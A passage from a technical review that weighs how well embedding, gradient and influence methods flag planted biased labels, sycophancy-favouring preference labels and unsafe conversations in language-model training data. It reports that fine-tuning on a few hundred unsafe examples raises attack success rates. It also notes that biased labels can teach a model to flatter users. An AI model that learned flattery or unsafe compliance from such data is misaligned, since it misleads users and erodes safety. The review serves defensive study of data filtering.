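| 100 | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| 150 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 300 | 150 of 450 (33%) | 100 of 350 (29%) |

Under this assumption, filtering makes the remaining data more biased whenever the planted examples outnumber the correct ones. Correcting the 50 wrong labels instead of deleting the examples would improve the data in every row.

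Gemma's gap went down, which counts against this explanation. Ada3's embeddings don't depend on the model being trained, and the paper gives a single precision figure for Ada3, so both models presumably had the same 100 examples removed. Removing safe examples should then have pushed both gaps in the same direction. The models might respond differently to the same data, but the simpler possibility is that at least one of the changes is noise.

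The gaps look imprecise. All are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if the test used 50 men and 50 women. In that case, the rise for Llama would amount to 6 test biographies and the fall for Gemma to 2. With that sample size and a model that answers correctly about four times in five, the standard error of a gap would be about 0.08. Neither change is clearly larger than the variation expected from the choice of test biographies.

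The order of the examples and other random choices in training also affect the final model, and one retraining run per model cannot separate their effect from the filter's. A single run per model can show little more than that filtering with Ada3 does not reliably produce a large improvement. Several runs per model would help, especially if compared with runs that remove 100 random examples and runs that remove 100 planted ones.

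Jiao and colleagues partly account for randomness in their own retraining test. They remove the top 30 examples and average the results over five rounds of generating responses, which reduces the randomness from sampling but not from training.

Even a good filter might have done little to reduce the bias. Ada3 left 100 of the 150 planted examples in the data, and gradient similarity left 89 or 83. If a model can learn the bias from 150 examples, 83 may also be enough.

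Other tests also suggest that the effects will be small. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examines behaviours that OLMo models pick up during supervised fine-tuning. For most of these behaviours, filtering with data attribution methods did no better than removing examples at random. One behaviour was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest did not make the phrase less common. Evidently, a model can pick up a habit from examples that don't display it. When that happens, detecting and removing every example that does display the habit would not get rid of it.

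### Preference labels that favour length or flattery

Developers often train chat models on preference data. They first train a reward model to predict which response a labeller picked, then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If labellers pick long or flattering responses regardless of quality, the chat model can learn to be long-winded or flattering.

Min and colleagues planted length bias and sycophancy bias in a public Anthropic dataset, using 15,000 pairs for each experiment. For length bias, they marked the longer response as preferred in 20% of the pairs, which reversed 984 labels (6.56% of the total). For sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate every response from 1 to 5 for flattery and agreement with the user. They reversed the label where the labeller had preferred the less sycophantic response and the two responses' scores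 differed by less than 1.5 points. This changed about 625 labels (4.17%).

The sycophancy task is difficult by design, because the reversed pairs are those whose responses differ only slightly in flattery. The models' ratings are also rough. On 100 responses that two researchers scored by hand, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, while the two researchers' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other.

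The clean references are held-out pairs in which the shorter response was preferred (for length bias) or the less sycophantic one was (for sycophancy bias). The embeddings are hidden states from the reward model, a version of Llama-3-8B already trained on the dataset with the reversed labels. This model could therefore have learned from the errors, unlike an outside model such as the one behind Ada3.

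The strongest competitor was influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair raises the reward model's error on the clean reference. Another simple baseline uses no reference set and flags pairs where the reward model gives the labelled winner a low probability. The last column for each bias shows the share of good pairs a developer would have to flag to catch 80% of the reversed ones.

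| Score | Length: AUROC | Length: AUPRC | Length: good pairs flagged | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: AUPRC | Sycophancy: good pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.066 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.042 | 80% |
| Nearest neighbour (clean reference) | 0.582 | 0.083 | 70% | 0.533 | 0.047 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance (clean reference) | 0.576 | 0.082 | 72% | 0.560 | 0.052 | 76% |
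| Model confidence (no reference) | 0.616 | 0.094 | 64% | 0.585 | 0.064 | 70% |
| Influence functions (clean reference) | 0.800 | 0.237 | 34% | 0.711 | 0.121 | 51% |

The main text of the paper gives the AUROC of the weaker methods as 0.6, which overstates the performance of the two distance scores. They would save a reviewer very little work. To find 80% of the pairs with length bias, a reviewer using the nearest-neighbour score would have to read about 10,600 of the 15,000 pairs, compared with 12,000 in random order and 5,500 in the order given by influence functions.

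Even these results overstate how well the distance scores work, because Min and colleagues used the planted labels to pick the best of up to 224 combinations of layer and k. In the sycophancy experiment, the AUROC of a random ranking would typically fall within about 0.012 of 0.5. The best of 224 independent random rankings would average about 0.53, close to the nearest-neighbour score's 0.533. The combinations are closely related, so chance alone would probably give a lower maximum, but 0.533 is still weak evidence of any signal.

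A simple rule that flags every pair in which the longer response won would probably have beaten both distance scores on length bias, without using a model. The longer response won in every reversed pair, so recall is 100%. In the held-out data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the same was true of the original training pairs, the rule would also flag 61% of the good ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.69. The number of labels that Min and colleagues had to reverse suggests that the longer response won about 67% of the time in the training data, which would lower the AUROC to 0.64, still above 0.58.

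A developer who suspects length bias should therefore measure length directly. Flattery is harder to measure, so the sycophancy results are more relevant to problems that a simple rule can't detect.

Min and colleagues also gave two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, three examples and asked them to choose the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false positive rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length-biased pairs than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the leads were 14.8 and 11.9 points. The nearest-neighbour score trailed influence functions on length bias by an average of 22 points across all false positive rates, so GPT-4o probably outperformed the nearest-neighbour score on length bias.

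### Reversing a label changes the embedding but barely changes the distance

The failure needs some explanation, because reversing a label does change the joined vector, by swapping its preferred and rejected halves.

Let c and r be the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, and let u and v be the averages of the corresponding vectors in the reference set. The similarity between the joined vector and the reference average depends on c·u + r·v, which can be rewritten as

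$$c\cdot u+r\cdot v=\tfrac12(c+r)\cdot(u+v)+\tfrac12(c-r)\cdot(u-v)$$

Reversing the label swaps c and r, which leaves the first term unchanged and flips the sign of the second. All the information about the label is therefore in the second term, while the first mostly reflects what the pair is about.

The second term is usually small. The two responses answer the same prompt, so c and r tend to be close together. The averages u and v are closer still, because they cover the same prompts and averaging cancels most of the differences between individual responses. Suppose all the response vectors have length 1, c and r are 0.6 apart, and u and v are 0.1 apart. The second term is then at most 0.03, so reversing the label changes the sum by at most 0.06. The sum can easily vary by more than that between pairs on different subjects.

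This calculation applies to a mean-embedding score, which Min and colleagues did not test. Straight-line distance from the average ranks a pair and its reversed copy in the same order as that score, since swapping the halves doesn't change the length of the joined vector. Mahalanobis distance can give the label more weight by rescaling each direction, and a nearest-neighbour score uses individual reference pairs, whose two responses differ more than the averaged responses do. Both methods must still detect the label's small effect among large differences in subject.

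The same reasoning suggests why the biographies were so much easier. The planted biographies all concern female physicians, so a score that responds only to subject can rank many of them near the top. The reversed preference labels are spread over cat toys, surfing, toothache and many other subjects, so subject gives almost no clue to which labels are wrong. Subject is the most likely cause of the difference, but the two experiments don't prove it, because they also differ in their embeddings and in the kind of reference set.

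Errors in the supposedly good labels may have made every method look worse than it is in the preference experiment. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged 100 random pairs from each training set with the original labels hidden. Not counting ties, they disagreed with the original label in 13 pairs from the length experiment and 33 from the sycophancy experiment. Flagging one of these pairs counts as a false alarm. Some of the planted reversals may also have corrected bad labels.

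The other is that the reward model in the length experiment had learned very little about which responses people prefer. With the original labels, it predicted the winner in 58.5% of held-out pairs where the shorter response won and 41.8% of those where the longer one did. Its overall accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. Hidden states from a better reward model might separate good and bad labels more clearly. But in the sycophancy experiment, the reward model had about 68% accuracy with the original labels and the distance scores did worse, so a better model might not improve the scores much.

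### Trusted pairs can still make a bad reference

A clean reference set also has to be free of the particular bias it is used to detect. Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment for influence functions, using as the reference the held-out pairs in which the longer response won. The labels on these pairs came from the same human labellers as the others and had not been altered. The AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, far worse than chance. Reversing the second ranking would give 0.798, so changing the reference almost exactly reversed the order.

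The ranking therefore depends heavily on the response length the reference favours. A developer who collected only detailed answers as trusted examples would risk flagging the good pairs and keeping the biased ones. Using all the held-out pairs together gave a usable but weaker detector.

The source of the reference also matters. Influence functions had an AUROC of 0.620 when the reference was 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, again chosen so that the shorter response won. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from a single keyword to long instructions, while the Anthropic prompts are mostly plain questions. HelpSteer2's responses also come from a newer model. The small number of pairs is unlikely to be the problem, since influence functions did about as well with 50 matching pairs as with the full set. Even with the mismatched reference, they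 ranked the reversed labels better than Mahalanobis distance did with a matching one.

The choice of reference also affects how the model performs after relabeling. Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the 6.56% of pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful, then retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on held-out pairs where the shorter response won, but fell from 44.9% to 40.8% on the other held-out pairs. Overall accuracy rose by less than 2 percentage points.

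The larger gain is also an optimistic measure, because the new model was tested on the same pairs that served as the reference. When Min and colleagues reversed 50% more labels, accuracy on those pairs reached 64.1%, higher than with the original labels. They suggest that the extra reversals corrected biases already in the dataset, which fits the errors that the human judges found. But accuracy on the pairs where the longer response won fell to 38.1%, so the model may have learned to prefer short answers. Testing on a separate set of pairs, balanced for length, would help distinguish between these explanations.

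Swapping a label has an advantage over deleting the example when the text is fine and only the label is wrong. Goodfire compares the two remedies on the OLMo 2 preference data. It ranks the pairs by the cosine similarity of a model's internal activations, then either deletes the top 30,000 or swaps their labels before retraining.

### Correcting a labeller with distance scores made the labels worse

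Min and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve a labeller's judgement. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 pairs of responses, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Alice's pairs were the clean reference.

The responses come with human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeller prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she values correctness most and dislikes verbosity. One of the five versions of Bob has weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he strongly favours complex, wordy answers. On average, the five versions agree with Alice on 73% of the pairs.

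The correction has three steps:

1. Score each of Bob's pairs against Alice's pairs, and treat the worse half as mislabelled.
2. For each pair, subtract the loser's four ratings from the winner's, and fit a linear classifier that uses these differences to separate the two halves.
3. Replace Bob's weights with the classifier's.

With influence functions, Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2%, and the cosine similarity between his weights and hers rose by 0.45. All three measures got worse with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours.

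The distance scores could have done this damage just by being uninformative. The procedure always treats half of Bob's pairs as mislabelled, although Alice disagrees with only about 27% of them, and it discards his old weights. If the ranking is unrelated to the labels, the new weights are arbitrary. A labeller with arbitrary weights would agree with Alice about half the time on average, well below Bob's 73% before the correction.

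## Results on planted harmful conversations

Harmful conversations should be easier for a similarity score to detect than reversed preference labels, because reversing a label doesn't change the text, while a conversation in which the assistant explains how to hurt someone has its own subject and vocabulary. The main evidence comes from the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, which uses an unsafe reference. In one test, their Rep-Sim method ranked planted conversations almost perfectly, but its results got much worse when the safe data included refusal examples.

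### How much harm a hundred conversations can do

Pan and colleagues started with 41,573 ordinary chats from UltraChat. They added 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, a dataset of real user interactions, and 127 refusal examples from the same source. The unsafe conversations made up about 0.23% of the data. (The paper gives the share as below 0.025%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on this mixture and tested it with 30 other harmful prompts from ToxicChat. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response, was 93.3% (28 of 30), compared with 66.7% (20 of 30) for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary chats alone.

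With 65 unsafe examples from another dataset, XSTest-Response, the number rose from 0 to 10 out of 20. In the same two experiments on Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 25 to 27 out of 30, which could easily be chance, and from 14 to 20 out of 20. These comparisons may understate the harm, because the mixtures also contained refusal examples, which tend to make a model safer.

Pan and colleagues did not run the Ada3 embedding baseline in this experiment, so the results don't show how a general-purpose embedding model would have done. Their score, gradient similarity with an unsafe reference, had an AUPRC of 0.520 on ToxicChat with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.445 for WildGuard. On XSTest-Response, WildGuard scored higher, at 0.859 to 0.741.

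On ToxicChat, the 100 conversations that gradient similarity ranked highest included 51 of the 97 unsafe ones. Pan and colleagues removed those 100 and retrained Llama-3-8B, but the attack success rate was still 86.7%.

### Rep-Sim against classifiers and gradient methods

Jiao and colleagues ran Rep-Sim on hidden states from Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with moderation classifiers, which need no reference set, and with gradient methods, which use the same unsafe reference as Rep-Sim. LESS, a refined form of gradient similarity, was the best gradient method on average. The table gives AUPRCs for data without refusal examples.

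| Score | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| WildGuard | 0.560 | 0.930 | 0.989 | 0.827 |
| Llama Guard | 0.445 | 0.916 | 0.985 | 0.782 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.388 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.704 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.294 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.695 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.499 | 0.615 | 0.767 | 0.627 |
| Rep-Sim, Pythia-1B | 0.374 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.672 |
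| Rep-Sim, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.632 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.759 |
| Rep-Sim, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.989 |

On the 8B model, Rep-Sim had a higher average score than every classifier. It led by a wide margin on ToxicChat and a smaller one on XSTest-Response, but scored just below WildGuard and Llama Guard on JailbreakBench. On the two smaller models, its average was below those of both WildGuard and Llama Guard.

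Rep-Sim also outperformed most of the gradient methods. Jiao and colleagues tested five gradient methods on each small model and three on the 8B model, and only LESS on Pythia-1B had a higher average than Rep-Sim on the same model. Rep-Sim needs only a forward pass through the model for each example, while a gradient method also needs a backward pass. In a separate experiment on choosing fine-tuning data, Rep-Sim took about 4 hours on one graphics processor and gradient similarity took about 9.

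Why Rep-Sim did so much better on the 8B model is unclear. The model's size may have helped, though the gradient methods mostly got worse on it. The training also differed. Memory limits forced Jiao and colleagues to use a batch size of 1 instead of 4, so the 8B model went through about four times as many updates. If Rep-Sim used hidden states from the fine-tuned model, those extra updates could have made the hidden states of unsafe examples more similar to each other. Running Rep-Sim on the model before fine-tuning would test this.

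The figures also depend on the size of the dataset. WildGuard's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.560 here and 0.445 in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, which had the same number of unsafe examples among four times as many chats. When there are more safe examples, more of them can outrank an unsafe one, so a developer with a million chats should expect an AUPRC below 0.989.

WildGuard probably had an advantage on XSTest-Response because the team that built WildGuard also released that dataset. Pan and colleagues suggest that the dataset's focus on explicit harm matches WildGuard's training data.

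### Refusals undo most of the advantage

The harder version of the test adds 66 refusal examples to the ToxicChat data, 121 to the XSTest-Response data and 100 to the JailbreakBench data. They make up about 1% of each dataset, yet they lowered Rep-Sim's average AUPRC on every model:

| Score | Average AUPRC without refusals | Average AUPRC with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.782 | 0.766 |
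| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Rep-Sim, Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| Rep-Sim, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Rep-Sim, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

Refusals barely affected the classifiers, but on the 8B model they moved Rep-Sim from ahead of the classifiers to far behind them. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request share most of their subject matter, which is what an embedding mainly captures. Jiao and colleagues attribute this drop to Rep-Sim's sensitivity to style even when the intent differs.

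A simple calculation shows how badly Rep-Sim confused the two. Suppose a score ranks every unsafe example and every refusal above all the ordinary chats, but orders those two groups at random among themselves. Its expected AUPRC then depends only on how many there are of each:

| Planted source | Unsafe examples | Refusals | AUPRC if the score can't tell them apart | Rep-Sim, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
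| ToxicChat | 97 | 66 | 0.61 | 0.602 |
| XSTest-Response | 66 | 121 | 0.37 | 0.638 |
| JailbreakBench | 70 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.514 |

On ToxicChat, Rep-Sim distinguished harmful answers from refusals almost exactly as well as chance. It did slightly better than chance on JailbreakBench, and on XSTest-Response it clearly told many of them apart. The average of 0.585 hides these differences. The average also depends on the number of refusals, and would be much lower on a dataset with ten times as many.

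Some of the differences between the two versions may come from a new model and not from where the refusals rank. Adding safe examples to a fixed ranking cannot raise its AUPRC, yet the AUPRC of LESS on the 8B model rose from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest-Response. The scores LESS gave the examples must have changed, presumably because Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on the data with refusals.

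This is a serious weakness for a developer who deletes whatever the score flags. Deleting the top 163 examples in the ToxicChat test might remove nearly all the unsafe conversations, but it would also remove nearly all the refusals, which teach the model to decline. The weakness matters much less to a developer who reads the flagged examples, since there are only 163 among the 10,163 in the dataset and a person can quickly recognise a refusal. WildGuard could help screen them, because refusals hardly affect it. Jiao and colleagues did not test WildGuard in combination with the score.

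### Retraining after removing the top 30

Jiao and colleagues ran their retraining test, which removes each method's top 30 examples, on the data without refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the retrained model's responses to harmful prompts from 1 to 5, and a grade of 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
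|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary chats and unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| After removing WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| After removing LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| After removing Rep-Sim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |

Rep-Sim's AUPRCs were 0.98 or more, so at least 29 of the 30 examples it removed must have been unsafe. The attack success rate on JailbreakBench still rose from 60% to 74%, and rose less on both smaller models.

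Some of the variation in these results is noise. On ToxicChat, all three models trained on filtered data did better than the model that had never seen an unsafe example, even though at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples were still in their training data. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 30, 10 and 30 prompts, with five responses to each. The reference sets are the same sizes, so the tests may have reused the reference prompts.

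Noise is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Rep-Sim and LESS. Across three models and three datasets, removing LESS's top 30 gave a lower attack success rate than removing Rep-Sim's in all nine comparisons. Yet Rep-Sim had the higher AUPRC in four of the nine and tied in another. The unsafe examples closest to the reference set may not be the ones that contribute most to making a model unsafe.

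### Recognising the source instead of the harm

In all these tests, the unsafe examples come from the same source as the reference set, while the ordinary chats don't, so the planted examples could rank highly just because of their source.

The JailbreakBench results suggest that something like this happens. All five gradient methods scored 0.999 or 1.000 on that dataset with both small models, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to its highly structured text. When they replaced the reference responses with unsafe responses written by Pythia-1B itself, the AUPRC of every gradient method on JailbreakBench fell to 0.007 or less, no better than a random ranking. They attribute the drop to noise in the model's responses, but losing the match in source would have the same effect. They did not test Rep-Sim this way.

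Jiao and colleagues also removed a comparable shortcut from another task in the benchmark, in which methods trace a model's factual statements to the training examples behind them. In earlier versions of that task, the correct examples shared words with the reference, and simple methods such as Rep-Sim did well by matching those words. The team broke the overlap by swapping names, for example replacing Microsoft with Google. Gradient methods then generally beat Rep-Sim.

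*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much results for malicious-prompt detectors can be inflated when the training and test prompts share a source. The detectors are linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled malicious and benign examples instead of using a reference set. Their input, a hidden state from the last token of the user's message, is similar to Rep-Sim's. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, then tested the probes on prompts from the same datasets used in training and, separately, on one dataset after training on all the others.

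| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random safe prompt outranks a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results for individual datasets also varied widely around the averages. Among the left-out datasets, the Llama probe caught 91% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 43% in HarmBench. In InjecAgent, the Llama probe caught 99%, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

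Using the same final-layer hidden states, a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. The dataset often reveals the label, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Ordinary text embeddings show a weaker version of this pattern, with an average similarity of 0.635 between texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between texts from different ones. A mean-embedding score can pick up the same shortcut without any training, because if the reference set comes from one dataset, its average already points towards that dataset's style.

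Fomin also tried a Mahalanobis-distance score, which needs no training. With a whole dataset left out, its accuracy was 5.8 percentage points below the probe's 81.8%, so distance scores don't obviously solve the problem.

The drop in Fomin's results can't all be due to style, since a new dataset usually brings new kinds of attack too. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a trained classifier was 100% accurate when the test prompts were a random sample of the data, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from the training set. Removing 14 features that seemed to identify particular datasets lowered Fomin's AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so he doesn't claim that such features cause the gap.

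Removing information about the source dataset from the vectors is also difficult. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Some of the directions that identify a source evidently also help to identify harm.

A test that holds out only the harmful sources can overstate how well a filter detects harm. Ahmed and colleagues tested their embedding filter on harmful prompts from three datasets that it had not seen in training, and it reached an AUROC of 0.990. But every benign prompt, in both training and testing, came from one dataset, AlpacaEval. A classifier that had only learned to recognise AlpacaEval prompts would therefore score well without having learned anything about harm. Also, 800 of the 2,568 harmful test prompts were in Bengali,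 so the filter may have identified many of them by language alone.

The refusal examples are the closest thing to a control in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, because they seem to come from the same datasets as the unsafe examples. Rep-Sim did not separate the two on ToxicChat. This would be expected if its score depended only on the source of a conversation, or if it depended on the harmful request and not on the answer. Adding harmless ToxicChat conversations to the ordinary data would distinguish between these explanations. If those conversations also ranked at the top, the score would be detecting the source rather than harmful requests.

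### Hate speech and spam within a single dataset

Research on text anomaly detection, which looks for texts unlike the rest of a collection, avoids much of this problem by taking the normal and abnormal texts from the same dataset. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TAD-Bench*, combined eight embedding models with eight detectors and tested them on six datasets. They labelled one class in each dataset as the anomaly and reduced it to about 3% of the texts. The reference set is the whole collection, including the anomalies, so it is neither purely clean nor purely unsafe.

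The table gives the best AUROC among the 64 combinations. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Dataset | Anomalies | Best AUROC | Normal texts flagged to catch 80% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 146 of 3,578 | 0.96 | 4% |
| COVID fake news | 53 of 1,173 | 0.95 | 6% |
| SMS spam | 144 of 4,969 | 0.88 | 20% |
| LIAR2 (fake news) | 62 of 2,130 | 0.79 | 38% |
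| Hate speech | 124 of 4,287 | 0.64 | 63% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 21 of 641 | 0.56 | 74% |

The result for offensive language is not evidence of a signal. The best of 64 attempts scored 0.56, and random rankings would often score that high with 21 anomalies. The hate speech result is probably real but too weak to be useful. Most combinations scored below 0.5 on hate speech, and one scored 0.30, meaning it usually rated hateful texts as more normal than other texts.

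Cao and colleagues found that hateful and offensive texts are scattered among the normal ones, while spam forms compact clusters. Spam has web addresses, garbled words and repeated patterns. Whether a post is hateful can depend on sarcasm, cultural references or the conversation around it, none of which changes the topic much. One of their ambiguous examples is a single line calling a whole movement racist.

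These figures show that harmful text is not always unusual, so a developer with only a clean reference will probably find spam far more easily than hate speech. The figures are consistent with Rep-Sim's high scores, because Rep-Sim had unsafe examples to compare against and these detectors did not.

Spam messages form compact clusters, which make them easy to see but can also hide them from a detector that relies on nearest neighbours. On SMS spam, with the same OpenAI embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score got 0.32, while a detector that looks for extreme values in individual entries of the embedding scored 0.88. The likely reason is that a spam message's closest neighbours are other spam messages in the collection, which make it look normal.

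A clean reference avoids this problem. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) fitted its detectors to normal texts only and tested them on an email spam dataset with the same counts as the one in TAD-Bench. Both benchmarks include LOF, a detector that compares how crowded a text's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' are. With the same OpenAI embedding model, LOF scored 0.40 when the reference included the spam and 0.93 when it didn't. A developer who uses the training set as its own reference could miss a batch of similar harmful examples in the same way.

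Even with a clean reference, the best embedding-based detector scored only 0.79 on SMS spam, while a model trained on normal messages to notice replaced words scored 0.94. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the odd numbers, formatting and urgent phrases in spam, which are easier to detect word by word.

Embeddings did best when the anomalous text was on a different topic. The highest score in NLP-ADBench, 0.97, was for finding entertainment stories among other BBC news. The benchmark has no hate speech dataset, and Li and colleagues chose abnormal classes that differed in meaning from the normal ones. Its high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well embeddings detect harmful text on the same subject as harmless text.

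A more elaborate detector probably wouldn't help much. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, compared 33 embeddings of each dataset and found that results depended heavily on embedding quality. Deep-learning detectors did no better than nearest neighbours when given embeddings from large language models.

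## Why text embeddings place safe and unsafe examples close together

The usual tests of text embeddings measure how well they group texts by subject, which is a different property from harmfulness. Instructions for a crime, a news report about it and a refusal to help with it can all share a subject, so an embedding model can do well on these tests while placing them close together.

### Topic outweighs negation and stance

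Developers train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) describes the usual objective, which is to raise the similarity within each pair and lower the similarity to the other texts in the training batch. Most of those other texts are about different subjects, so a model can do well by matching subjects and gains little from distinguishing a passage that agrees with a text from one that contradicts it.

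Benchmarks for embedding models also reward similarity of topic. Hongliu Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the standard scale for rating sentence similarity runs from 0 for different topics to 1 for complete equivalence, with no place for contradiction. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated on this scale and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. He then checked whether eight leading embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to its original partner.

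| Human rating of the original pair | Cases in which the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (unrelated) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly equivalent) | 23% |

One example is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models placed the headline closer to its negation than to a near-paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. The similarity between the headline and its negation was at least 0.93 in every model.

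A screening score will have the same weakness. If an unsafe reference includes advice to mix two dangerous chemicals, a warning never to mix them will probably score higher than harmful advice about another danger.

Embedding similarity is also likely to miss unsafe text that only implies its purpose. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) tested embedding models that chatbots use to work out what a user wants. The models placed sentences that reject an intention closer to that intention than sentences that only imply it, such as "I am hungry" for wanting to order food. A harmful request that hints at its purpose could therefore score as less similar to known unsafe examples than a text that condemns that purpose.

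Opposite opinions, like a sentence and its negation, can have similar embeddings. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, explain that the two sentences in their title get similar vectors because both are about a taste for the same food. Sparacino and colleagues measured how often this causes mistakes by giving embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for it or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. If the collection held equal numbers of arguments for and against, a model that matched topics perfectly but ignored the instruction would retrieve the wrong side 50% of the time, so the instruction had a fairly small effect.

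They also deleted words from the query one at a time and recorded how the similarity changed. Deleting the stance word, such as "supporting", changed the similarity to a wrong-side argument by only 0.036 on average. Words in the claim accounted for 75% of the total change, and words in the instruction accounted for the rest. This split is weaker evidence than the retrieval errors because it adds up the effects of all the words, so a long claim would get a large share even if every word mattered equally.

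Further training on opposing arguments about the same claims cut the wrong-side share from 39.7% to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share with the right stance and the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. A developer could train an embedding model in the same way on harmful and harmless texts about the same subjects. However, that would take many labelled examples, and the resulting model would be close to a moderation classifier.

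Changing an example's label can alter the text less than adding a negation does. In the gender-bias data of Pan and colleagues, changing the label from "physician" to "nurse" replaces one word after a whole biography.

### Veiled insults, an early comparison

*Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared embedding similarity with influence scores on offensive posts. Its models are old and its figures are mainly of historical interest, but its design avoids a flaw in several later tests, which took harmful and harmless examples from different sources.

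Han and Tsvetkov collected social media posts that human annotators had judged offensive but that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, rated no more toxic than ordinary Reddit posts. They put 2,000 of these veiled insults, labelled as harmless, into a training set with 8,000 truly harmless posts. Both groups came from the same collection and had the same average rating from the detector, so source and crude vocabulary did little to distinguish them. They then added some openly offensive posts, trained a classifier on the data, and used 100 other veiled insults as an unsafe reference.

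| Score | Veiled insults in the top 500 | Veiled insults in the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 100 | 400 |
| Embedding similarity (unsafe reference) | 162 | 570 |
| Training loss (no reference) | 267 | 775 |
| Influence functions (unsafe reference) | 259 | 806 |
| Gradient similarity (unsafe reference) | 290 | 961 |

Embedding similarity did better than chance but worse than every other method, including a baseline that ranks examples by how badly the classifier fits their labels. One failure shows the influence of topic. The reference post was a claim that only a woman's chastity matters in choosing a wife. The post with the closest embedding was a harmless question on a related subject, whether misandry could count as sexual harassment in a lawsuit.

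The comparison puts embeddings at a slight disadvantage because they came from the classifier. Its training labels marked veiled insults as harmless, so training may have moved their embeddings closer to those of harmless posts. An outside embedding model would not have been trained on these labels and might have scored higher.

### Harm in the relation between prompt and response

Sometimes whether a training example is harmful depends on the prompt and response together. *BeaverTails* (2023), an early safety dataset, labelled each question and answer as a unit. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers a safe alternative, while another starts to list the steps. Only the second interaction is harmful, even though the prompt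 is equally harmful in both.

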